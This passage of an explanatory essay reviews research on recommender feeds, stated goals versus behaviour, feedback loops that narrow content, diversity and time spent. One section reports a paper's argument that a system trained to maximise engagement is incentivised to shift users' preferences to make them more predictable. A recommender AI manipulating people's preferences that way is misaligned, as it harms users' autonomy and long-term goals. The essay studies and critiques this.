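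### Building a feed for somebody else

The 20 young Americans in the study by Kim and colleagues, who had favoured reliable news with their coins but not while scrolling, also built a news feed for an imaginary user. Each participant chose a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative, and described what an ideal feed for that person should prioritise. They then ranked 15 Facebook posts, discarding any that didn't belong, and explained their decisions aloud. Afterwards, the researchers showed them the same posts ranked by the engagement they had originally received.

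The participants' feeds had less in common with the engagement feed than random feeds did, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's d = −0.67). Trustworthy sources appeared near the top of the participants' feeds, which most participants found more satisfying. These feeds also had room for entertainment. Eleven participants spoke in favour of accuracy and five in favour of entertainment, and one was happy to include entertaining posts until people started "throwing insults back and forth".

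The design made such a difference likely. The researchers had chosen posts to contrast reliable with unreliable sources, and had admitted only people who already showed such a gap. The engagement feed also wasn't personalised, so it could have been a poor match for almost anybody. The researchers used imaginary users to relieve participants of the pressure to look good. But people may choose more wholesome news for a stranger than they would want for themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the task differed from how people think about their own feeds.

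Four participants built feeds that resembled the engagement feed. Two did this on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two stated a sincere preference for an educational, trustworthy feed, but they couldn't recognise the posts that would satisfy it because they didn't know which news outlets were reliable. The same could happen to the learner, since a beginner in Spanish can't easily tell a good teacher from one who merely sounds confident.

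### The case for trusting what people do

Milli and colleagues note that economists have usually given more weight to what people choose than to what they say. One reason is that people may say what sounds good. The learner gives up nothing by telling a survey that she wants Spanish. But when she had both football and verbs in front of her on Tuesday, time spent on one was time she couldn't spend on the other.

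The Twitter audit partly tests this objection. The researchers built each person a new timeline from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. These timelines contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who were mainly trying to look good would probably have rejected attacks on the other side too. Their answers therefore seem fairly honest, but giving people what they ask for could also leave them with a more one-sided feed.

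Another objection is that people's goals can be vague or out of date. A participant in the study by Kim and colleagues observed that someone might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. "Learn Spanish" could mean learning to order dinner in Madrid or to read novels, which call for different lessons. But records of behaviour go out of date too, as with the feed that keeps showing posts about an illness after the scare is over. Learners can at least read a written goal and cross it out, which is much harder to do with months of viewing history.

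People's choices also contain information that their answers leave out. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, stress that people have private knowledge of what they want. They write that less screen time may be good on average, but not for someone who needs that time to make sure they are receiving the benefits they are entitled to. Similarly, the learner may know that she is too tired to study verbs tonight. Kleinberg et al. concede that quick, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable situation.

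This is a good reason to keep using behavioural data, but not to trust all of it equally. Likes and reposts on X matched people's values reasonably well, but replies didn't. In the two-selves model, a long session is good evidence of a happy user when the content has low moreishness and similar value throughout. Even Twitter's ranking did slightly better overall than showing the newest tweets first, so a company that ignored engagement entirely might give its users a worse feed.

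The remaining objection is that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. Ludwig and colleagues use a simple equation to compare the positions people take on this:

**error = what a person chooses − what they would choose on careful reflection**

Reflection includes all the information the person could feasibly have had at the time. People who defend revealed preference assume that the error is zero, or too small to justify interfering. People who favour nudges, such as enrolling workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, assume that most people err in the same direction. Designers of ordinary recommender systems implicitly assume that errors average out to zero after accounting for the person and the situation. That last assumption fails if, for example, tiredness makes nearly everyone watch one more clip.

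Ludwig and colleagues don't think nudges solve the problem, because people want different things. In a savings programme they give as an example, 28% of workers who met a financial adviser raised their contributions immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. A single rule for everyone would have gone against what many of them decided.

An app that hid football from the learner because its designers thought languages were better for her would clearly be paternalistic. Helping her with a goal she chose herself is less so. But if she asked for Spanish in January and keeps choosing football in March, a company that insists on Spanish overrules her later decision, while one that follows her viewing overrules the earlier one, usually without asking which she wants it to follow. Paternalism is therefore a good objection to taking the football away, but a much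 weaker one to asking her again, or to giving lessons a bonus in the ranking while leaving the football a swipe away.

### How to tell whether a goal is considered

Ludwig and colleagues propose a test in which a company could give a small random sample of users more information and other suggestions, then see whether they change their choices. People who have already thought the matter through should change less often. The company might show the learner that she watched thirty football clips and one lesson on Tuesday, tell her roughly how much practice a beginner needs, and ask whether she still wants more Spanish. If she does, that is evidence that the goal reflects what she wants, but if she changes her mind, the feed already matched her preferences.

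Someone who says out of habit that she wants to learn Spanish may keep saying it whatever the company shows her, so a stable answer isn't enough by itself to show what she wants. Her answer would be more convincing if she gave it both on a tired evening and on a free morning, and if she had to give something up for it. For instance, she could be asked to divide twenty places in her feed between Spanish lessons and football, and then use that feed for a week.

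The two-selves model also suggests a way to get some evidence from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking people how long they want to spend on a service and comparing this with how long they actually spend. If the learner wanted to watch five items and watched eight, the overrun is three, which corresponds to a p of 0.75. They warn against just minimising the overrun, because a person who never opens the app has no overrun.

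A company could also put a pause in the feed. In the model, a pause makes little difference to someone who still wants to be there, but gives someone who is watching on impulse a chance to leave. If the learner often leaves when a pause appears at eleven, this supports her claim that she wants to stop then, although she may leave just because the pause is annoying. If she says the next morning that she was glad to stop, and says so again a few weeks later, the company has much better grounds for believing her.

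## How repeated learning changes the range of material shown

A feed learns only from what it has shown. If the learner's app shows her forty football clips and two Spanish lessons in an evening, it collects forty reactions to football, two to Spanish, and none to the lessons it left out. Those reactions influence the next day's selection, which produces the next set of reactions. This feedback loop can turn a slight preference into a lopsided feed even if the person's tastes stay the same.

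### A feed with two topics

Suppose the app has only two topics, football and Spanish, and starts by giving each of them half the places in the feed. The learner watches 60% of the football clips to the end and 50% of the lessons. After each round, which might be a week, the app gives football the same share of places that it had among the videos she finished. If s is football's current share, a is her watch rate for football and b is her watch rate for Spanish, football's next share is:

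**s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)**

Say each round contains 100 videos. In the first round she finishes 30 of the 50 football clips and 25 of the 50 Spanish lessons, so football gets 30/55 of the next round, or about 55%. She now finishes more clips than lessons both because she likes them slightly better and because she sees more of them. Football's share rises to 59% in the third round. The ratio of football to Spanish grows by a factor of a/b, or 1.2, every round, like compound interest. After ten rounds it is about 6.2 to 1, and football has 86% of the feed.

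If the app had divided the places only once, in proportion to her watch rates, football would have stayed at 55%. It reaches 86% because the app keeps counting football's extra showings as more evidence that she wants it.

The app can limit this by always splitting a fifth of the places evenly between the two topics and filling the rest by the formula. Football's share then settles near 66%.

| Round | Football's share, formula only | Football's share, a fifth of places split evenly |
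|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% |

The reserved places also help the app respond when her behaviour changes. If her Spanish improves after the tenth round and she starts finishing 70% of the lessons, lessons make up more than half the feed again after four rounds with the reserved places. Without them it takes twelve rounds, because the app at first shows her so few lessons that her higher completion rate has little effect on the feed. If lessons had disappeared completely, they would never come back.

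The model leaves out many things, most obviously boredom. When football fills most of her feed, the learner may start skipping clips she used to finish. Suppose her watch rate for football falls steadily, from 60% when football has half the places to 50% when it has 70% of them. She then finishes football clips and lessons at the same rate, so football's share stops at 70% even without reserved places.

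The model also leaves out new interests. Its feed has only two topics, so she can't discover bread recipes there. Nor can she search for a teacher or open a video that a friend has sent. The model has no variety rules either. X and Meta apply such rules to repeated authors, and a similar rule for topics would work much like the reserved places.

Many large services sort by score, which could fill the top of her feed with football much faster than this formula does. But a well-built ranker predicts how likely she is to finish a video once she sees it, so showing her more football wouldn't in itself raise its estimate of her interest. It could correctly estimate her watch rates at 60% and 50%, provided it kept showing her enough lessons to collect the data it needs.

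### When the person may be changing too

The first version of the model keeps the learner's tastes fixed, but a month of football clips might make her care more about football. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers who study such preference shifts either borrow a theory of how people change or try to learn the pattern from data. One such theory is biased assimilation, in which people move towards ideas that already fit their own. By analogy, someone who mildly likes football would like it more with each clip, while lessons would change her tastes little.

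A small shift of this kind speeds up the loop. Suppose the learner's watch rate for football rises by one percentage point each round, from 60% in the first to 69% in the tenth. Football then reaches 93% of the feed instead of 86%. The two feeds look much alike from the outside, since both start evenly split and end up mostly football.

The rising watch rate does not prove that her tastes have shifted, because it would also rise if they had stayed the same and the app had become better at picking clips she likes, or if the season had reached its final weeks. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* explains that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

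The paper also argues that a system trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change people's preferences in ways that make them more predictable. A training process that rewards whatever increases watching over several months will favour a sequence of videos that turns a casual viewer into a devoted one, as long as devoted viewers watch more. A system that only predicts a viewer's reaction to the next clip has less scope to do this, although its choices may still change the viewer by accident.

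To separate a shift in taste from better selection, a company could randomly assign users to either a balanced feed or the usual one. Before and after, it would show both groups randomly chosen football clips and lessons. If the usual feed raised users' interest even in the randomly chosen clips, better selection couldn't explain the increase.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to anticipate preference shifts before a company releases a system. The method uses data on how people's behaviour changes after different recommendations to estimate how a new system would affect them. It then penalises the system if the predicted shifts stray too far from those considered "safe". Safety can be judged against, for example, the user's initial preferences or what those preferences would have become under random recommendations.

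In tests with simulated users, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe shifts. The users were simulated because checking the estimates required knowing people's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly in real people. With real users, a company could check only whether the method predicted behaviour correctly. The paper also acknowledges that its "preferences" are whatever drives behaviour at a given moment, which doesn't capture what people want in the long term. The method could therefore detect that a feed was making the learner keener on football, but not that she was giving up on Spanish, unless someone added her goal to the standard of comparison.

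### One person's variety and everybody's

Whether real feeds narrow depends partly on whose variety researchers measure. Individual diversity is how varied one person's material is, and aggregate diversity is how widely all users' consumption is spread across the catalogue. The two can move in opposite directions. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues imagine four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender gets all four to consume A and B instead, each person consumes more varied material, but no one consumes the other half of the catalogue.

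Their own experiment, on Spotify, found the reverse. It covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw ten suggestions on a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

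The personalised shelf raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.90%. The researchers measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all of someone's listening falls into one category and increases as it spreads over more. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Moving from an even split between two categories to a 70/30 split would lower a person's entropy by about the same amount.

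That comparison isn't entirely fair, because personalisation also drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they may have had narrower tastes. The researchers therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have played a podcast whichever shelf they saw. Entropy in this group fell by 11.29%, nearly the same amount, so the newcomers don't explain the result. Meanwhile, listeners became more different from one another, and the researchers' measure of aggregate diversity rose by 5.96%.

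In this experiment, personalisation narrowed each person's listening through a single round of matching. A feedback loop can't have been the cause, because Spotify chose the ten suggestions in advance and didn't update them, and the shelf disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast.

The experiment also gives some evidence about whether personalised suggestions change people's tastes. People in the personalised group also played more podcasts from other parts of the app, and their listening there was 3.31% less diverse. Their tastes might have changed, or they might just have found a show on the home screen and gone back to it through their library. The effects shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalised suggestions apparently had no lasting effect on what people listened to, although years of them might have one.

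Other experiments have had mixed results. Holtz and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Claussen and colleagues also found that personalisation reduced individual diversity, but that Lee and Hosanagar found in the same year that a recommender reduced aggregate diversity and left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. The studies used different recommenders in different settings, and they measured diversity differently. Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were spread over products, while Holtz and colleagues looked at categories. Someone who buys five different crime novels has made diverse purchases if products are counted, but not if categories are.

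### Netflix and the spread of viewing

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) examines aggregate diversity in a much larger experiment, which Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group and gave the other group every improvement it released during that time. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the test compares a newer system with a slightly older one.

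The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each title's share and adds the squares. The index is 0.25 if four titles each have a quarter of the viewing, and 0.52 if one has 70% and the others 10% each. The improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated by this measure, and viewing 1.2% less concentrated. Netflix recommended the most popular 5% of titles less often, and mostly recommended moderately popular ones instead. The less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained.

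Hours of viewing also rose by 0.37%, so the wider spread didn't reduce engagement. This is strong evidence about Netflix's catalogue as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one subscriber. Millions of people could each watch a narrow selection, and viewing would still be widely spread if their selections differed. The closest figure to an individual measure is the number of distinct titles subscribers played, which rose by 1.2%, while their total number of plays rose by only 0.62%. Subscribers were therefore trying slightly more titles, but these could all have been in the same genre, such as crime drama.

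*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with one of three simpler systems. The estimates come from a statistical model of viewing, built from the records of two million American users, rather than from an experiment. The first system recommends titles at random, the second recommends the same popular titles to everybody, and the third uses matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering similar to what Netflix had used ten years earlier.

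| Replacement for the current recommender | Predicted change in engagement | Predicted change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Here engagement means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day, and concentration is the same index as in the Netflix experiment. The current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations would. Matrix factorisation, an older personalised system, would concentrate viewing nearly as much as a list of hits, which suggests that personalisation doesn't have one fixed effect on aggregate diversity.

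The researchers checked the model against a real experiment that made some categories more or less prominent. Its predictions about which titles people would switch to correlated with the results at 0.86. This is encouraging, but the experiment changed the recommendations much less than replacing the whole system would. The version of matrix factorisation was also basic and untuned, which may make the current system look better by comparison.

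Netflix employed everyone who worked on the experiment. Five of the six researchers on the counterfactual study were employees with a financial stake in Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor. These ties are no reason to dismiss the findings, since few outsiders could run such a test, but outsiders also can't easily check the findings.

### Test accounts and real people on TikTok

Observing a feedback loop from the beginning requires new accounts with known interests. Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 automated accounts in the summer of 2024 for *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025). They assigned some accounts an interest in gaming, some an interest in food and some both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags for a match with the account's interests. If the video matched, the account liked it, watched it again up to three times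 and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account skipped to the next video after playing 5% to 10% of it. Most accounts ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos.

TikTok usually began to show many more videos on an account's topic within the first 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. The increase came after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts and 140 for food accounts. Over the whole run, 67.4% of the videos shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52.3% of those shown to food accounts were about food. In five of the gaming runs, only 2.3% to 3.6% of videos were about food.

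The accounts interested in both topics come closest to the two-topic model. They reacted identically to gaming and food, so the model would predict an even split. But the researchers estimated that these accounts' feeds settled at 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% other things. Something other than the accounts' behaviour favoured gaming. TikTok may have had more gaming videos, or its software may have recognised them more easily. Someone who likes football and Spanish equally could therefore get mostly football.

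Even in the accounts with the strongest amplification, about a third of the videos matched neither interest. TikTok seems to keep some room for other material, like the reserved places in the model, and this stopped the feed from narrowing completely within a week. The researchers can't say whether it would have narrowed further over several months.

They also counted how many of the hashtags each account saw were new to it. Accounts with more matching videos saw a smaller proportion of new hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), relates this to a trade-off between personalisation and diversity. Some of the correlation is nearly automatic, because gaming videos tend to share hashtags, so an account that sees more of them will see fewer new ones. The correlations also come from only about a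 dozen accounts for each interest.

These accounts were far more consistent than people. They liked every matching video, followed every creator, and never got tired. This consistency probably explains why they received more matching material than the 30% to 50% that Vombatkere and colleagues estimated for real users. The researchers also had no neutral accounts to compare them with, because TikTok detected and removed the ones they tried.

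Real viewing histories look less settled, because a feed can be narrow on one day but fairly broad over six months. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected the TikTok histories of 100 people and used a model that analyses pictures and sound to sort the videos into 100 groups. On a typical day, a person spent about half their viewing time on just five groups. But about four of those five were different the next day, and over six months, a person's top five groups took up only about a fifth of their viewing time.

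This finding is hard to apply to a goal such as learning Spanish because the sorting can put different topics in the same group. One group consists of people talking into microphones, which could include a football podcast, a comedian and a language teacher. The feed might also rotate through many formats while staying on football. Some of the daily turnover must also be due to chance, since one evening's viewing is a small sample to divide among 100 groups.

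In a related study, 68 people used their own TikTok feeds for ten minutes and rated the quality of the videos. They gave slightly higher ratings to sessions that differed more from their history. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to a more or less familiar feed, but the association fits the idea that people get bored with familiar material. If they do, a company that wants satisfied users has its own reasons to vary what it shows them.

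### Does a narrower feed hold people longer?

If narrower feeds also kept people watching, the learner would see fewer lessons and have less time away from her feed. Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *WATCHLENS* with 30 university students, who used an experimental video app for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The app contained 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. After choosing a video, students saw suggestions for what to watch next. For two days the suggestions came from the same category as the current video, and for the other two they came evenly from all five. Half the students started with each version.

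The median student watched for 1,078.5 seconds per session (about 18 minutes) with similar suggestions, compared with 700.2 seconds (just under 12 minutes) with varied ones. With similar suggestions, students watched 25 videos per session instead of 23, spent longer on each one, and were less likely to return to the main feed after a video. The chance of leaving the app was about the same, at 2.5% with similar suggestions and 3.0% with varied ones.

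Because each student tried both versions in a balanced order, the suggestions probably caused the difference, but it is less clear that their narrowness did. The students had chosen the current video themselves, so suggestions from the same category were also more likely to suit them. A varied list that was well matched to each student might have had the same effect. The students also had to use the app for 20 minutes a day, so longer sessions could have meant fewer sessions. Measuring how much personalisation adds to a person's total time would require other experiments.

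The Spotify results suggest the opposite. Among people who would have played a podcast anyway, the personalised shelf made listening about 11% less diverse, yet they played slightly fewer podcasts, by 0.082 per person. All the extra streaming came from people who would otherwise have played none. This is only a partial test, because podcasts are much longer than TikTok videos and a shelf of ten suggestions isn't an endless feed. Still, the experiment was randomised and very large, and it shows that existing listeners' choices can become narrower without their listening more.

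In *Can't Stop Scrolling*, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues looked for a link between addiction and the range of videos watched among 10,111 users of a large Chinese short-video app. They surveyed 239 people about signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down, and 137 met the questionnaire's threshold, which isn't the same as a clinical diagnosis. The researchers then trained a classifier on the respondents' viewing records and used it to label the remaining users. Users labelled as addicted had watched a smaller share of the app's broad and middle-level categories than the others had. At the most detailed level, such as individual football teams, the two groups had watched about the same share.

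This is only a correlation, and it is weak evidence. The classifier used the number of detailed categories a person watched as one of its inputs, so its labels weren't independent of what the researchers wanted to compare. When they tested it on people from the survey, it was right about two thirds of the time on average. A different measure gave mixed results, and at the broadest level more of the non-addicted users fell below the typical range. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show whether narrow feeds lead to heavy use or heavy use gives the app more data to narrow the feed.

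Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, used a simulation instead. They started from an economic theory in which consuming something now makes it more appealing later. Their version estimates how much a person likes the current video:

**preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT**

C measures the time spent on this video, and T adds up earlier viewing in the same session, with older viewing counting for less. (a and b don't mean the same here as in the two-topic model.) If w is positive, what someone has already watched makes the next video more appealing. In records from one Chinese short-video app, w was positive on average, and the researchers calculated that the pull of a session peaked after 6.7 minutes, before fatigue set in.

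They then trained a language model to imitate viewers and gave these simulated viewers a more varied order of videos, which also favoured less popular ones. The peak moved forward to about 2.3 minutes, and w became negative. But no real person saw the varied order. The researchers had also trained the simulated viewers with the same equation they used to measure the result, so the simulation mainly shows what follows if the equation is right. Because the new order changed both popularity and variety, the researchers can't tell which of the two mattered.

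The same paper suggests that similar content is a main cause of fatigue, which seems to conflict with its advice to use variety to discourage long sessions. Both could be true at different points in an evening. A run of football clips may hold the learner's attention for ten minutes and then bore her, and a bread recipe might then keep her from closing the app. For adult users, the researchers propose that companies identify when users reach this saturation point and schedule videos so that people keep coming back without burning out. Such a feed could show her football, bread and comedy and score well on measures of diversity without including any Spanish.

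## What personalisation does to the time people spend

The most direct way to measure how much time personalisation adds is to turn it off and leave the rest of the app unchanged. This has been easier for outside researchers since 2023, when TikTok began offering people in the European Union a feed of more general content to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Tubefilter's *The E.U. is getting a depersonalized TikTok algorithm* (2023). If the Spanish learner switched to that feed and watched less, personalisation was probably part of what had kept her watching. It is harder to find out whether she then spent the spare minutes on Spanish.

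### Turning personalisation off on TikTok

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a study from the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. They had their normal feed in the first week and a less personalised one in the second. They answered a daily survey and sent in screenshots of their usage, so the time figures don't depend on memory. In the second week they used TikTok less often and for less time. They also regulated their use better, but enjoyed it less.

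Everyone had the personalised week first, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have affected the results. People who have to report their screen time may start cutting down once they see the numbers, whatever is in the feed. If half the participants had started with the less personalised feed, such effects would mostly have cancelled out. A week is also too short to show whether people would get used to the new feed or give up on it.

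The loss of enjoyment makes it harder to say whether the participants were better off. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the learner watched eight items of a very moreish feed (v = 2, q = 0.8, p = 0.75) and got a utility of 2. If turning personalisation off made the clips easier to leave (p = 0.5) and less valuable (v = 1.6), she would watch six items, but her utility would still be 2 because the gain in control would exactly offset the loss of pleasure.

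*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which lasted two weeks and involved 612 people in the EU. One group turned personalisation off while a control group used TikTok as normal, and both groups answered questions before and after, according to a conference abstract, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on how people felt about their political opponents.

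The control group rules out most of the alternative explanations that weaken the smaller study. But problematic use is about how hard people find it to control their use and how much it disrupts their lives, which isn't the same as how many minutes they spend. The participants also knew which feed they had, and someone who has just turned off a feed with a reputation for being addictive may expect to feel more in control. Nearly every experiment of this kind has the same weakness, because people can usually tell when their feed stops suiting them. In this one, they noticed that the app had become less responsive to their preferences, which can be a loss. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, people who found TikTok more responsive tended to report better moods.

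### Four weeks as a guest on Douyin

Two trials on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also included a group that gave up the app. In the first, registered as *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), the researchers planned to divide members of the public and university students into three groups of 75. One group would log out and watch as guests, so that Douyin could no longer use their history. Another would stop using Douyin, and the third would carry on as usual. The treatment lasted four weeks, from 31 May to 26 June 2022.

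*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that the people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group after the four weeks. They also reported working or studying more efficiently, and viewed the app more negatively. The people who had given up Douyin did not significantly change their use afterwards, and their mental health was worse. Neither group's cognitive ability or political polarisation changed.

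The finding about work and study comes closest to a stated goal, but it relies on people's own impressions. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, sets out the plan for the second trial, in which participants rate their efficiency over the past month from 1 (their worst ever) to 10 (their best possible). People who accept money to log out of a distracting feed may expect to get more done and answer accordingly. But if expectation fully explained the gain, people who gave up Douyin altogether should have reported one at least as large, and the published summary mentions none for them.

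It is also odd that the people who had watched as guests used Douyin less once they could log in again, while those who had avoided the app did not. The guests may have lost the habit, but four weeks away should have weakened the other group's habit too. The guests' recommendations may also have become outdated, because Douyin had received no new data from their accounts for a month. With about 75 people in each group, the difference could also be partly due to chance. In the second trial, the researchers planned to ask people whether the recommendations had got worse.

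Logging out also removes the feed of accounts a user follows and the videos her friends send her, so some of the fall in use might come from losing contact with friends rather than from losing personalisation.

The second trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, with a planned 250 people in each group, according to its registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025). People in the two treatment groups could earn 10 yuan a week for following the rules, and a program checked eight times a day whether they had logged in. Every participant had to upload weekly screenshots showing the time spent on each app. At the end, the researchers planned to ask whether people had spent more or less time than before on reading, exercise, hobbies, family and friends, which should give at least a rough idea of where the time went. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, lists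 no results.

### Patience and a sense of control

A feed might also interfere with a goal without taking any time from it. Learning Spanish takes patience, because the benefit may be months away. In a summary of a talk, *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, Li describes two ways a personalised feed could affect people's patience. It removes the need to search for something good, which might make them less willing to wait for other things. But it may also put them in a better mood, which could make them more patient.

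Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, describe experiments with Chinese students on how recommendations affect patience. In the laboratory, about 300 students browsed short-video apps for a fixed time, half of them with recommendations turned off, then answered questions about choosing between the present and the future. In the field, about 200 students took part for four weeks, and a third of them turned recommendations off. Turning recommendations off made only the men more patient, which the researchers attribute to men's preference for highly stimulating videos.

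In the laboratory version, both groups browsed for the same length of time, so any difference in patience must come from what they watched or how they found it. But the researchers registered the trials in May 2025, two years after finishing them, so the registration can't show that they had planned to compare men with women. A difference that appears in only one subgroup is more convincing if the researchers predicted it. Answers to survey questions about the future are also weak evidence of whether someone will spend an evening studying irregular verbs.

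Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, studied whether people feel that their choices are their own. For 14 days, Chinese undergraduates replaced their personalised feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first or drew on their social connections. They kept using the apps as normal, so the trial didn't test how personalisation affects the time people spend. The students reported seeing a broader range of material, but the range they reported moved back towards its earlier level once they returned to personalised feeds. Their sense of making their own decisions fell at first and then recovered.

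The evidence is weak because it consists of the students' own reports. Zhu and Wang also acknowledge that the replacement feeds introduced other influences, such as making friends' activity more visible. But if the initial dip is real, a study lasting only a few days could measure people while they were still adjusting and miss how they felt later.

### Newest-first feeds on Facebook and Instagram

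The best evidence on time comes from an experiment that Meta ran with outside researchers around the 2020 US election, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Some consenting participants got feeds with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and they were less active on both. An effect over three months is unlikely to be only surprise at a new feed.

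Some of the fall may be due to the loss of generally popular posts or to other changes in the feed. The newest-first feeds contained more political and more untrustworthy material on both services, though less uncivil material on Facebook. People may have left because the feed had become worse for everybody. A newest-first feed that includes posts from a person's friends is also still partly personal, so the comparison may leave out some of the effect of personalisation. A cleaner test would rank posts by general popularity for one group and by individual interest for the other, as Spotify did with podcasts.

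Even if personalisation caused the entire fall, the difference in time would be modest for many users. Someone who spent an hour a day on Facebook would spend 12 minutes less.

### Where the time goes

Those 12 minutes are a change in time on an app. Total screen time and time for a goal also matter. Total screen time stays the same if the person spends the 12 minutes on YouTube instead, and time for a goal may stay the same even if she puts the phone away. Most of the experiments measure only time on an app.

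In the 2020 study by Allcott and colleagues, deactivating Facebook freed about 60 minutes a day for 27 days and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. People also spent more time with others offline. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that in a later study, people who left Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks gained about 0.05 standard deviations. These improvements are small, and a person could become slightly happier without making any progress towards a goal.

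The brief draws on a 2020 experiment, which Brown also cites for its phone limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe it in the full working paper, *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install Phone Dashboard, which logged the open app every five seconds while the screen was on. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. At the start, participants spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 on these six.

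The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other, so some people received both:

- **The bonus** paid people to use the six apps less for three weeks. They earned $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 per hour saved.
- **The limit** let people set a daily maximum for each app, with changes taking effect the next day. When someone reached the maximum, the app closed. Most people could get more time, but many of them had to wait up to 20 minutes for it.

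Both treatments reduced use of the six apps, but the time went to different places.

| Change in minutes per day | Bonus | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The six apps on the phone | −56 | −22 |
| Other apps on the phone | No detectable change | +12 |
| The six apps on other devices (people's own estimates) | −8 | +4 |

Under the limit, more than half of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the phone, and about 4 more went to the same services on a computer or tablet. People therefore gained roughly 6 minutes, compared with more than an hour under the bonus. The calculation is rough, because the figures cover different weeks and people estimated their use of other devices from memory. But counting only the six apps would make the limit appear to free three or four times as much time as it did.

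Allcott and colleagues leave the difference between the treatments unexplained. One possible reason is that a limit interrupts someone who already has her phone in her hand. When the learner's video app closes at 9:40, opening a game takes less effort than finding her Spanish book. The bonus gave people a reason to plan the whole day differently, although they would have earned just as much by switching to games.

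Phone Dashboard could not track what people did after they put the phone down. In the surveys, people in both treatment groups were less likely to report losing sleep over their phones, using them to procrastinate, or staying on them longer than they had intended. The bonus group also reported better concentration. Less procrastination suggests that some of the time went to things people had meant to do, but the researchers did not ask what those things were or measure whether they got done.

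A Chinese study of short videos (Liao and Huang, 2025) found that exposure to them worsened mental health, plausibly because people spent more time working and less time sleeping and exercising. Employment rose, with larger gains among people with little education, people in rural areas and mothers of young children. Short videos may therefore have helped people who wanted to find work and hindered those who wanted to sleep more. The study concerns short videos as a whole, so it can't show what personalisation contributed.

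Even time that people spend away from all screens may be of little use for a particular goal. The learner needs an unbroken half hour for a lesson, but 22 minutes a day might be made up of short waits, such as two minutes at the bus stop and three in the lift queue at work. If she recovers time at half past eleven at night, it is better spent asleep. And if she has half an hour free at nine but is too tired to study, tiredness as well as the feed is keeping her from the lesson.

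### How much of their use people would rather do without

The two treatments also let Allcott and colleagues estimate how much of people's use exceeds what they would choose in advance. They call this digital addiction, meaning a combination of habit formation (using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow) and a self-control problem (people use it more than they had planned to).

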